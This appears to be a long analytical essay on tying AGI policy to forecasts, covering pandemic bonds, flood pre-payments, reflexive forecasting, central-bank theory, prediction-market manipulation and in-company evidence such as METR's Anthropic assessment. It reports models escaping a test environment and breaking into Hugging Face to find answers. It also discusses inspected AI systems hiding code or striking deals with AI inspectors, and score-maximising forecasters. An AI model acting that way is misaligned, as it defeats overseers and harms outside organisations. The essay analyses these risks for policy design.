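The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020) reported that bond investors had received almost $100 million in interest by the end of February, before any country had received a payment for Covid-19. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19* called the funding "small and not rapid". The Bank did not renew the insurance.

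Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, blames the growth condition for much of the delay. Case numbers are erratic early in an outbreak, so the designers built in a twelve-week wait. By the time the trigger fired, 59 of the poorest countries had reported cases, and the signs of a severe crisis had been visible for some time. Meenan adds that the facility might easily have paid nothing if case counts had followed a slightly different path. He can only guess why the condition was included, but one likely reason is that a trigger that fires less often costs less to insure.

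The delay came mostly from what the independent certifier had to certify, and the certifier itself does not seem to have been the problem. AIR Worldwide reported three days after its data period ended and had no discretion that anyone could dispute. But the trigger counted cases and deaths that had already happened, whereas the one in Bangladesh used a forecast. An opinion article, Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, describes this as a choice between acting early at the risk of overreacting and waiting until there was no doubt. The designers chose to wait when they required seven conditions to hold at once.

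If an AGI trigger required Metaculus, an expert panel and a prediction market all to agree before anyone spent money, the forecast with the most distant date would always decide when it fired. The expert panel's median in spring 2026 was 2050, for a harder definition of AGI, so a five-year rule that also required the panel's agreement would not have fired that summer. Designers who want several sources could instead average the forecasts or require only two of the three to agree.

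The facility also had a smaller cash fund that a committee could spend at its discretion. The fund paid out $61.4 million in response to two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the money moved within days of approval. A fixed rule is therefore not always faster than a committee. It helps mainly when the committee would hesitate, and it is reasonable to expect committees discussing AGI to hesitate.

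### What follows, and when it ends

The case for committing money in advance depends on early help being better than late help. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fast Action for Floods* with a randomised trial in 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Every household in the main comparison received a single payment of about $115 in Nepal or $41 in Bangladesh, some within days of the flood's peak and others a month or more later.

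A few weeks after the flood, households paid early were eating somewhat better, scoring 2.4% higher on a food index, and were less depressed and more satisfied with life. Once the other households had been paid, the two groups were about equal, so the early group gained for a while and lost nothing later. These effects are modest. Every village flooded, so the trial measured only the value of paying sooner, not the cost of paying out for a flood that never comes.

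Droughts give more time to act. *Anticipatory Action* (2025), by the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, reports that during the 2023–2024 drought in southern Africa, aid reached people six to ten months earlier than usual and yielded a net benefit 30% higher than a traditional response. OCHA helps run these programmes and has an interest in their success, though it calls the estimate conservative.

Planning a response is easier for floods and droughts than for AGI, because everyone already agrees that hungry people need food or money. The arguments of April 2022 showed that people who accept a short AGI timeline still disagree about what to do. A trigger can't settle that disagreement, but it forces people to have it before the date arrives. The plan for Bangladesh specified how much money each agency would get, what it would do and by when. An equally detailed AGI plan might release an approved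 budget for a named safety institute to hire inspectors, and require the responsible minister to report to parliament within thirty days. One government could take those steps alone. A pause in training would also need the agreement of rival companies and countries, so it is a poor action to attach to a first trigger.

A precise rule would make the certifier's job fairly easy. A statistics office could record the published forecast at a fixed hour each day and announce when the ninety-day average crosses the threshold. The plan would need to name a substitute in case Metaculus changes how it combines forecasts or closes the question. It would also need a rule for when the question resolves, because the forecast will disappear once judges decide that general AI has arrived, which is presumably when the government would most want its programme to continue.

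Thresholds also go out of date. The planners in Bangladesh chose 85 centimetres above the danger level to mark an unusual flood, but four floods exceeded it between 2016 and 2020. Hassan suggests that climate change or silt in the river may be responsible. Similarly, the condition in the ten-year rule for general AI has been met for more than three years, so it no longer distinguishes one month from another. A trigger should therefore have an expiry date, when its owners either set a new threshold or retire it.

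### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, the best-known indicator of global danger, has no trigger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, has published it since 1947. The closer the clock's hands are to midnight, the closer the Bulletin's experts think humanity is to destroying itself. The clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and at 90 seconds in 2023.

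Newspapers all over the world report the Doomsday Clock's setting each January. An official who mentions the clock in a meeting can expect colleagues to recognise it, unlike the Metaculus date. However, a minute on the clock doesn't correspond to any probability or period, so nobody can score it or put it into the cost–loss formula. No government has promised to act when the clock reaches a particular minute either, and the Metaculus date could become just as famous without committing anyone to act.

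### A proposal to regulate AI by forecast

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes attaching an action to forecasts. Most existing plans tie precautions to what an AI system can already do. Abaluck argues that this may be too late, because a dangerous ability can appear before anyone tests for it.

He would have a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasting systems that could read the code, training records and research notes of every leading laboratory. Each system would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if a laboratory went ahead with its plans. When the combined estimate passed a threshold, the laboratory would have to stop developing its most advanced models while people carried out an audit. It could resume once the forecast risk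 of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. In his example, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without extra safeguards against biological misuse. The forecast is whether access to the model will then contribute substantially to an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. This is much closer to the harm than either Metaculus question, and it specifies a company, a period and an action.

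Under Abaluck's plan, the forecasts would come from machines with inside information rather than from Metaculus, though the machines would also be given public market prices. Only the probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator would leave the secure computers, because the machines would be reading trade secrets. The public could not check the reasoning. A trigger can work without public understanding, but a company ordered to stop on the basis of a sealed document would probably go to court.

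Abaluck also acknowledges that laboratories might hide information, which he would punish with heavy fines, loss of permission to train models and criminal charges. The AI systems under inspection might hide code or strike deals with the AI systems inspecting them, so he suggests using forecasters from different developers and not telling laboratories which ones. He doesn't expect this to prevent all evasion.

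It is also hard to show that the forecasts are accurate. Disasters are too rare to provide a track record, so Abaluck would test the systems on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. That is sensible, but the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks suggested that skill at short-range questions may be little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

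The proposal depends on conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts quoted in the column expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

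Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a regulator. A company that releases a powerful model without safeguards is probably careless in other ways too, and the risk of disaster after such a release partly reflects that wider carelessness. Forcing the company to add the safeguards might therefore reduce the risk by less than the forecast suggests. Abaluck accepts that the regulator would ideally know how much each possible measure would lower the risk, but he thinks those forecasts would depend too much on the details of the measure. He thinks his version can show that some action is needed, though not which action to take.

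Abaluck leaves the threshold mostly open. His one example is that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. That threshold is very high by the cost–loss rule. If a pause cost a hundredth as much as the disaster and prevented half of the expected loss, it would be worth ordering at a 2% risk. Abaluck says that even a modest risk of extinction could justify a shutdown, and he calls for separate work on where to set the threshold.

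## What happens to a forecast once action depends on it?

A forecast of AGI can change the outcome it predicts, an effect known as reflexivity. A flood forecast doesn't affect the river, but companies and governments can respond to an AGI forecast, and a trigger is meant to make sure that they do.

Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody intervenes. A government has promised to order a slowdown if the published forecast reaches 50%, and the slowdown would cut the chance to 20%. If forecasters publish 50% or more, the government acts and the chance falls to 20%, so the forecast is too high. If they publish less than 50%, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 60%, so the forecast is too low. No forecast here is self-consistent, meaning that it would still be right after people had reacted to it.

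A forecast can be correct only if the government's response is unpredictable. If the government acts with probability q when the forecast is exactly 50%, the chance of AGI is 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q), or 0.6 − 0.4q, which equals 0.5 only when q is 0.25. A 50% forecast is therefore correct only if the government keeps its promise a quarter of the time, which defeats the purpose of a trigger.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that feedback of this kind made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that he had been too pessimistic. If the outcome responds to the forecast without any jumps, at least one forecast will come true after publication. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, any unbroken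 line from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal. The government's promise breaks the line at 50%, where the chance drops from 60% to 20%, so the guarantee no longer applies.

A gradual response would avoid the jump. If the slowdown began at a forecast of 30% and tightened steadily until it reached full strength at 70%, the chance of AGI between those points would be 90% minus the forecast. A forecast of 45% would then be self-consistent. Several triggers, each prompting a small step, would come close to this, though some actions, such as signing a treaty, are hard to do gradually.

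Doubt about the government's resolve would also smooth the response, but it creates a different problem. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) model a forecaster who wants to minimize squared error but doesn't know how strongly a policymaker will react. A more extreme forecast provokes a bigger reaction, which makes the outcome harder to predict, so she does best to report a milder number than she expects. They suggest this could help explain a pattern at the US Federal Reserve. In the late 1980s, a one-point rise in the staff's inflation forecast went with roughly a one-point rise in actual inflation, but by the mid-2000s the relationship had turned negative.

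### Asking what would happen without a slowdown

Forecasters could instead answer "If the government orders no slowdown, will AGI arrive by 2035?" The answer is 60% whether or not anyone publishes it, and the government can apply its 50% threshold to that number. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example about Covid. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and the distancing prevents those infections. No single forecast can be right, but forecasters can give two correct ones, one for infections with distancing and one for infections without it.

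The method works only if the condition covers every way the forecast could affect the outcome. Even if the government did nothing, a published forecast of 60% might attract investors to AI companies or prompt a rival state to start a crash programme, and either would change the chance of AGI.

The drawback is that once the government acts, nobody can settle the question. If it orders a slowdown and 2035 passes without AGI, the 60% forecast may have been right or far too high. The platform has to cancel the question, and the forecasters' track record will cover only the cases in which the government did not act.

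Forecasters can also exploit the fact that the platform never scores a forecast for the option not taken. Suppose the true chances are 45% without a slowdown and 20% with one, so the government should do nothing. If a forecaster reports both honestly, the platform scores her 45% forecast, and her expected Brier score is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25. If she reports 55% instead of 45%, the government orders the slowdown, and the platform cancels that question and scores only her honest 20% forecast. Her expected score is then 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Lower is better, so she gains by causing an unnecessary slowdown. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example and prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. The incentive is strongest for a single adviser, since one user among 1,900 can rarely decide the result.

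### Central banks and bank regulators

Economists met the same problem when they asked whether central banks should use other people's forecasts to guide policy. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, studied a bank that adjusts its policy until private inflation forecasts equal its target. In a model where prices adjust slowly and shocks hit both supply and demand, they show that such a policy typically has no rational expectations equilibrium, meaning no situation in which people forecast as well as their information allows, taking the bank's reaction into account.

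If a central bank wanted 2% inflation and always achieved it, forecasters would predict 2% whatever happened. Their forecasts would then contain no information about the shocks the bank had to offset, so a bank relying on them couldn't keep inflation at 2%. Bernanke and Woodford also found that looser rules based on forecasts are prone to multiple equilibria, so it is unclear where the economy will end up. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful but that a central bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

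In *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, the blogger Bill Woolsey (2011) objected that the two economists assume all forecasters know the one true model and have accurate information. If that were so, he wrote, the central bank could just hire one of them. Real forecasters disagree, and people who forecast AGI disagree more than most. Woolsey's objection to the exact result is fair, but feedback can make a forecast less informative even when forecasters disagree.

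Woolsey also describes a use of private forecasts that Bernanke and Woodford accept, in which a central bank feeds other people's predictions of economic shocks into its own model. In the same way, a government worried about AGI could ask forecasters about next year's computing power or benchmark scores and estimate the longer-term risk itself. If it then ordered a slowdown, the order would come too late to change most of those numbers.

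In *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2009), Bond, Goldstein and Prescott studied a regulator who uses a bank's share price to decide whether to step in. In a simplified version of their model, the regulator wants to rescue any bank worth less than 50, and a rescue adds 10 to its value. Traders know exactly what each bank is worth. If they expect a rescue, a bank worth 45 trades at 55, the same price as a healthy bank worth 55, so the regulator can't tell from the price alone which one needs help.

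The regulator can tell the weak bank from the healthy one if her own inspectors are accurate enough. If they can value a bank to within 4, they will put the weak bank between 41 and 49 and the healthy one between 51 and 59. If they can be wrong by 6, the two ranges overlap. Bond and colleagues prove that the regulator can carry out the policy she wants only if her largest possible error is less than half the value a rescue adds. In this example, that limit is 5. Just below the limit, she may still end up in an equilibrium where she intervenes too often. If her information is poor enough, the model has no equilibrium, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown in trading.

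These results assume that the market knows more than the regulator and that her errors have a fixed maximum. They also depend on her action raising the price. If the regulator closes weak banks and their shareholders lose money, a low price always means a weak bank and the problem disappears. An AGI slowdown is like a bank rescue, because it lowers the forecast when the danger is high. A published chance of 20% could mean that AGI is far off or that forecasters expect a slowdown.

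Bond and colleagues say a second market would help if it paid out when the regulator intervened. For AGI, the second question would be whether the government will order a slowdown. If forecasters give AGI a 20% chance and the slowdown a 100% chance, and a slowdown is known to cut the chance of AGI by 40 percentage points, then the chance without a slowdown must be 60%. A government that acts whenever this calculated figure is above 50% avoids the circularity, since the three probabilities are consistent with its decision. But it has to know the size of that cut, and nobody has measured the effect of a slowdown on AGI.

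### What it costs to move the number

Tying action to a forecast gives people a reason to manipulate it. An AI company facing a slowdown would want a later date, and so would its shareholders. Someone who believes that AGI will probably kill everyone would want an earlier date, and might consider submitting a few false forecasts a minor wrong.

Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* points out that manipulating an election market works only if the trader can move the price and the new price then changes how people vote. The second step is doubtful, because voters would have to see the odds and back the apparent winner because of them. With a binding trigger, the law guarantees that a large enough change in the forecast leads to action, so experience with elections probably understates the temptation to manipulate the forecast.

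Submitting a false forecast on Metaculus costs no money. The general-AI question had about 1,900 forecasters in mid-2026, but because recent forecasts count for more, 35 new accounts would carry about a third of the total weight. If they all put their probability on very early dates, the combined forecast would reach 50% where everyone else's reaches 25%, since a quarter of the others' two-thirds share supplies the remaining sixth. The median would therefore move from November 2030 to the old lower quartile, March 2028. If the 35 accounts chose very late dates, it would move to the old upper quartile, October 2036.

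This assumes that all 1,900 forecasts are still active and that Metaculus doesn't notice the new accounts, though it may well do so. The effect would also fade as other people updated their forecasts. If the trigger required the forecast to stay past its threshold for ninety days, the manipulators would have to keep re-entering their forecasts, but that takes only a few clicks.

In a market, manipulators have to risk money, but often very little. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's elections to the US Congress, using data up to 10 August. Traders had bet less than $10,000 in 87% of them. A $100 bet would have moved the price by at least 5 cents in 69% of those small markets that had current offers to buy and sell. A move of that size is enough to push a forecast past a threshold it was already near.

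The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026) reported on election day that the platforms say prices quickly correct after a large bet. The $100 figure doesn't contradict them, since it describes only the first jump in the price, not how long it would last. Amuse on X's *How to Rig a Prediction Market*, from a partisan newsletter, gives an example from the heavily traded Texas Senate race. In late October, a buyer would have needed about $124,000 to take every offer on the Republican below 51 cents. The last trade could then have been at 52 cents while other traders were still bidding only about 35 cents. A trigger should therefore use the average price over days or weeks, never the last trade.

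Traders would probably correct a manipulated price more slowly in a market on AGI. Suppose a manipulator pushes a contract on AGI by 2035 down to 30 cents when it is worth 35. A trader who buys it and waits nine years can expect a gain of about 17%, or 1.7% a year, which is hardly worth the risk. She would earn more per year if the price recovered sooner, but she can't count on that while the manipulator is still selling.

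Wealthy manipulators may also be able to outlast the traders who try to correct the price. Older markets limited how much each person could stake (PredictIt's limit was $3,500 per market), while some newer ones allow positions of several million dollars. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study, cites theoretical and empirical work indicating that well-funded traders may keep prices out of line with the evidence for long enough to matter.

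### What the election markets show

Manipulation is hard to recognise even afterwards. *How a French gambler's huge bet spiked Trump's odds on Polymarket* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reports that a French trader used four accounts to bet more than $50 million on Polymarket that Donald Trump would win the 2024 US presidential election. The market gave Trump a 66% chance while national polls were almost level. Polymarket found no evidence that the trader was trying to boost the odds, and Trump won. An official could not have told from the price alone whether the trader knew something or wanted to create an impression.

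The 2026 midterms were a larger test. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that the markets' favorite won in 91% of Senate races and 95% of House races, according to The Straits Times' *Most winnings on Polymarket midterm bets went to top 1% of bettors*. That was about as accurate as an average of six ordinary forecasting models. Kalshi's own analysis, which used Brier scores, found that its forecasts had beaten most models. Manipulators evidently didn't ruin the forecasts overall, but most congressional races aren't close, so we can learn little from these percentages about the contests where a small push would matter most.

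Few people set the prices. On Polymarket, 819 accounts took 91% of the winnings, and many of them were automated or belonged to professionals. In *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, a Kalshi spokesperson told CBS News that skilled traders make the market more efficient. That is plausible, since a market can be accurate because a few well-informed people dominate it. But a government that acted on its prices would depend on those people, usually without knowing who they were.

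Some traders could also influence the outcomes they bet on. KSL's *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* (2026) reported that Kalshi suspended several candidates for betting on their own races and blocks campaign workers from election bets. An AGI market would face a similar choice about employees of the leading AI companies, who have the strongest motive to mislead but also know the most about how close AGI is. Banning them would keep out both the false forecasts and some of the best ones.

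### When AI systems supply the forecasts

AI forecasters, which are now close to the best humans on short-range questions, could make thin markets harder to manipulate. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. At that price, hundreds of AI agents could watch every small market and bet against any price that looked wrong. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but that little easy money was left there. If so, AI traders have already corrected many of the errors that people were too busy to find.

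But AI agents that run on the same two or three models will tend to make the same mistakes, such as underestimating AI progress, so a hundred of them aren't a hundred independent judges. Users can't easily fix this by asking for a different outlook. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI instructed to assume a short timeline raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow.

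AI also creates new ways to cheat. Someone who wants to move the Metaculus date could have a program run the 35 accounts and write a plausible comment for each. Metaculus leaves declared bots out of its aggregate, but a bot could pose as a person. Since AI forecasters read the web, a manipulator could also plant misleading articles. The companies that build the underlying models could have a motive to bias them, because a slowdown would hurt those companies. Alexander suggests trusting whichever AI wins money from the others in prediction markets. That would work for elections, but a bias that affects only long-range questions about AGI could go undetected for years.

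AI forecasters have one advantage on conditional questions. They will answer a question about what a slowdown would cause even if nobody can ever check the answer, while a person betting in a market needs the question to be resolved to get paid. To test how good such answers are, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Success in a game is weak evidence about AGI, but researchers can't run such a test in the real world.

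### Panels, several sources, delay and scoring

A closed panel is the simplest defence against false accounts. If a government chose 30 forecasters and weighted them equally, a manipulator would have to persuade ten real people, each with a reputation to lose, to gain the influence of 35 new accounts on Metaculus. The government would still have to decide whether to admit company employees. A panel also does nothing about reflexivity, since even 30 honest forecasters could not give a forecast that stays true in the opening example.

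Using the middle value of three sources would force a manipulator to move two of them. This helps less if the sources copy one another, for example because panel members and AI systems both look at market prices. In the model by Bond and colleagues, watching a second security of the same bank removes the mistaken equilibria when the regulator's own information is fairly good, but doesn't help when it is poor.

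If the government kept the forecast secret until it had decided, manipulators couldn't see whether they had pushed it past the threshold, and forecasters couldn't copy the current number. The loop would remain, because forecasters who know the rule can work out that a high forecast leads to a slowdown. Economic theory is divided on secrecy. Bond and colleagues find that a regulator learns more from prices if she publishes her own information first. Bond and Goldstein, in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, conclude that a government should limit transparency in some respects. An earlier draft, *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (2009), explains that a government that acts on prices can weaken traders' incentive to use what they know. Publishing every forecast after a month's delay would at least let outsiders check for manipulation.

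Better scoring is the least promising remedy. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that when a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is usually not the self-consistent one. In the gradual slowdown example, the self-consistent forecast was 45%, but a forecaster who controlled the published number would get a slightly better Brier score by choosing about 47%. The higher forecast would lead to a stricter slowdown and cut the chance of AGI to 43%, making the outcome slightly easier to predict. The gap is small here, but an AI trained to maximise its score might find much larger ones.

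Boeken and colleagues describe scoring methods that avoid this, but they fit AGI badly. One rewards forecasters according to how well the resulting decision turns out, which is little use if nobody survives the bad outcome to settle the rewards. Another needs at least two observed outcomes for each action taken, which a one-off event can't provide. A third works if the decision-maker sometimes picks an action at random, so that every conditional forecast has some chance of being scored. Few ministers would agree to this, because the government would occasionally have to leave a 60% risk alone so that forecasters had a reason to report honestly.

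## Do tests of AI systems and reports from inside companies make a better alarm?

A test of what an AI system can already do has one advantage over a forecast, which is that nobody can make the result wrong by acting on it. In 2026, companies, outside evaluators and employees all gave warnings based on such tests or on what they had seen at work. These warnings can be compared with the Metaculus date in the same year.

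Most of these warnings appeared after the median date for general AI on Metaculus had fallen by more than two years, to November 2030. That drop had happened by 26 July at the latest.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

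The letter's only evidence about timing is that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", with no date or probability given.

Like the 2023 extinction statement, though, it worked better as an alarm than as evidence. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination.

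Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, explained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that so many people could sign because the employees asked governments to prepare ways of slowing down later, not to slow down now. People could therefore agree without believing that it was already time to slow down. In Granovetter's terms, people have low thresholds for supporting a small request. But this broad agreement left open when anyone should use these measures, so the letter contains no trigger.

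The letter also followed an alarming security incident at OpenAI. AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reported that OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The models were taking a test of hacking skill and broke in to look for answers, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had felt the incident "very viscerally" and was a little surprised that more people had not. OpenAI paused its testing while it improved the isolation of its test environment.

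This was a warning shot in the sense used by AISafety.info, and it led OpenAI, the company responsible, to take a specific action. OpenAI could not have learned from a forecast which test to stop. But the warning came only after the models had broken into another organisation's computers, and the next such incident may not be as harmless.

Metaculus's change may have come only days before the letter, and possibly after news of the break-in, so we can't tell whether forecasters anticipated anything or reacted to the same event.

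### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

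METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

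The main public evidence is a combined score on many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. The public learned of the faster growth about a year after it began.

Employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls and interviews, those using the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both figures can be right. For example, if AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold but doesn't speed up the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. But the employees may be exaggerating.

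Controlled measurement has the opposite weakness, because it can understate AI's effect. METR had earlier asked software developers to do some tasks with AI and some without, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the resulting speed-up at 4 to 20%. METR (2026) considered its own estimate too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it. Someone looking for a clear alarm could have found estimates of AI's effect on productivity ranging from a multiplier of 1.04 to one of 12.

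The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR listed the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If it was a fifth slower than normal, progress since then has been about 1.5 times the normal rate, not 1.9. The estimate could also be too low, if METR gave too little weight to signs that growth had sped up further in recent months or to real-world effects that benchmarks miss.

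### What the public could check

Most of the evidence that METR found most informative does not appear in the public version. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. The summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, contains an admission that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Even researchers who saw all the evidence were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

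Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason raises a real dilemma, because the most convincing proof that a company has found a way to speed up research is a description of how it did so. That reason is also convenient for a company that benefits from keeping its methods from rivals.

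Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. Ten days later, it announced that six METR employees had roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto their findings, and they could publicly challenge redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators got less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

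The American Conservative's opinion article raises a conflict-of-interest concern about METR. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but the article describes it as partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

METR has criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports, which is some reassurance that it isn't only trying to please the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its case on automated research. It criticised the small sample and framing of Anthropic's staff survey, and thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research a lot before it could do all of it. In November, METR said that the public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's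 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Still, the findings were not clearly bad for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before.

### Three years in less than three months

The report had its clearest effect on people who were already forecasting AI. The AI Futures Project is a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. It updates its forecasts every few months. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates for the automation of programming at least a year earlier, mainly because of METR's tests of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. In August the group moved the dates slightly earlier again and felt "somewhat more confident".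 It judged that events were unfolding 70 to 90% as fast as in its scenario.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the changes.

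They started from METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the increase means that AI alone made it about 1.7 times as fast. Daniel Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. It also put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

How surprising this is depends on which value in METR's range is correct. If overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of 1.24, close to the 1.2 that the group used for May in one of its calculations. The surprising result assumes that the middle of the range is correct, and it is stated with the caveat "if they're right".

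One of their new estimates also relies on unusual results from their existing model, which had just failed a test for reasons they could not settle on. They kept only the simulated histories that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which few had done, and found a median of February 2027. They also had simple extrapolations of recent trends, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Relying on signals from inside companies therefore doesn't avoid the volatility of the Metaculus date. One report moved Lifland's median by about three years in less than three months, roughly as much as the general-AI median has moved over the whole of 2025. A minister who had planned around the August forecasts would have had to redo the plan in November.

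### Should people have changed their minds sooner?

Mowshowitz thought many people were reacting to something they could have known already. "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago," he wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the acceleration publicly, and he asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to show. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in the document accompanying its Opus 5.5 model. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

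Carlsmith's complaint about predictable updating applies here too. It is partly fair, but a company's statement about its own speed is weaker evidence than an outsider's. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has doubled. The company would announce a doubling 90% of the time if it had happened and, because it has something to sell, 60% of the time if it hadn't. After the announcement, the reader should be 60% confident that progress has doubled. Suppose METR would confirm the doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it hadn't. METR's confirmation should then raise the reader's confidence from 60% to about 92%.

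The reader had no reason to make that jump earlier. Before METR published, the reader would have given it only a 52% chance of confirming the doubling, and a report that found none would have cut the reader's confidence to 25%. Mowshowitz's question does apply to anyone who thought METR was almost certain to confirm the doubling, since they had no reason to wait for the report.

He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and also warned against plans that would fail if one arrived later.

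METR's report may also have been useful to people it didn't surprise, because citing an independent non-profit is less embarrassing than citing an AI company's praise of its own work.

### A threshold met by expectation

Unlike a report or a letter, a company threshold is meant to trigger action when it is crossed. Anthropic published the first such scheme, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes it, the company tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and doesn't release a model it finds too risky until adequate safeguards are in place.

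In May 2025, the scheme led Anthropic to apply a stricter level of protection to Claude Opus 4 than to any earlier model, after evaluators found that it might be able to help novices make such weapons. The company acted without proof that the model could do so. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said only that the company's modelling suggested this "might be possible".

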